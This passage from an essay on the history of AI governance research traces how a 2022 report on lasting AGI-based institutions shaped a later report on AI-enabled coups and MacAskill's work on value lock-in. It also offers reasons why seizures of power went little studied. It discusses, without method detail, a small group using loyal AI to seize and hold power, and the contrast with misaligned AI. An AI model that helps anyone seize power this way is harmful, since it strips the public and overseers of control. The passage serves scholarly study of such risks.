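The early texts probably had more influence on what some of these authors thought was at stake than on when they wrote or which mechanisms they studied. Without the 2022 report, the coup report would lose its main support for the claim that rule could last indefinitely, but keep its account of how a coup could happen. MacAskill's essay would lose much more, since AGI-based institutions are his leading example of how values could last.

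### Why the early texts led to little work on seizures of power

Finnveden helped write both the 2022 report and the coup report, which appeared two and a half years later. The delay is surprising because the 2022 report had left open how an institution would become dominant. The reasons for the delay can only be inferred.

Finnveden and colleagues did not address how a small group could defeat everyone else, perhaps partly because their argument assumed dominance. They wanted to show only that lasting institutions were feasible, and this assumption made their case easier to examine.

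Timing probably mattered too. If AGI was unlikely to arrive for several decades, detailed rules for AI companies and armies could seem premature, because nobody could know which companies would lead or how governments would use their systems. By 2025, Davidson and colleagues could make recommendations for existing practices, such as developers writing documents that set out how their models should behave.

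Many researchers may also have thought that misaligned AI was the more urgent problem. Yudkowsky had argued that it was premature to discuss what AI should do before anyone knew how to control it. On this view, a dictator's plans for loyal AI would matter only if alignment succeeded. The coup report weakens that reasoning, because a person might use AI to seize power before discovering that it was not loyal.

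Bostrom, Dafoe and Karnofsky had all raised the subject, but each treated it as one danger among several. Very few people were working on lock-in, so the choices of two or three researchers could largely determine which questions went unstudied for several years.
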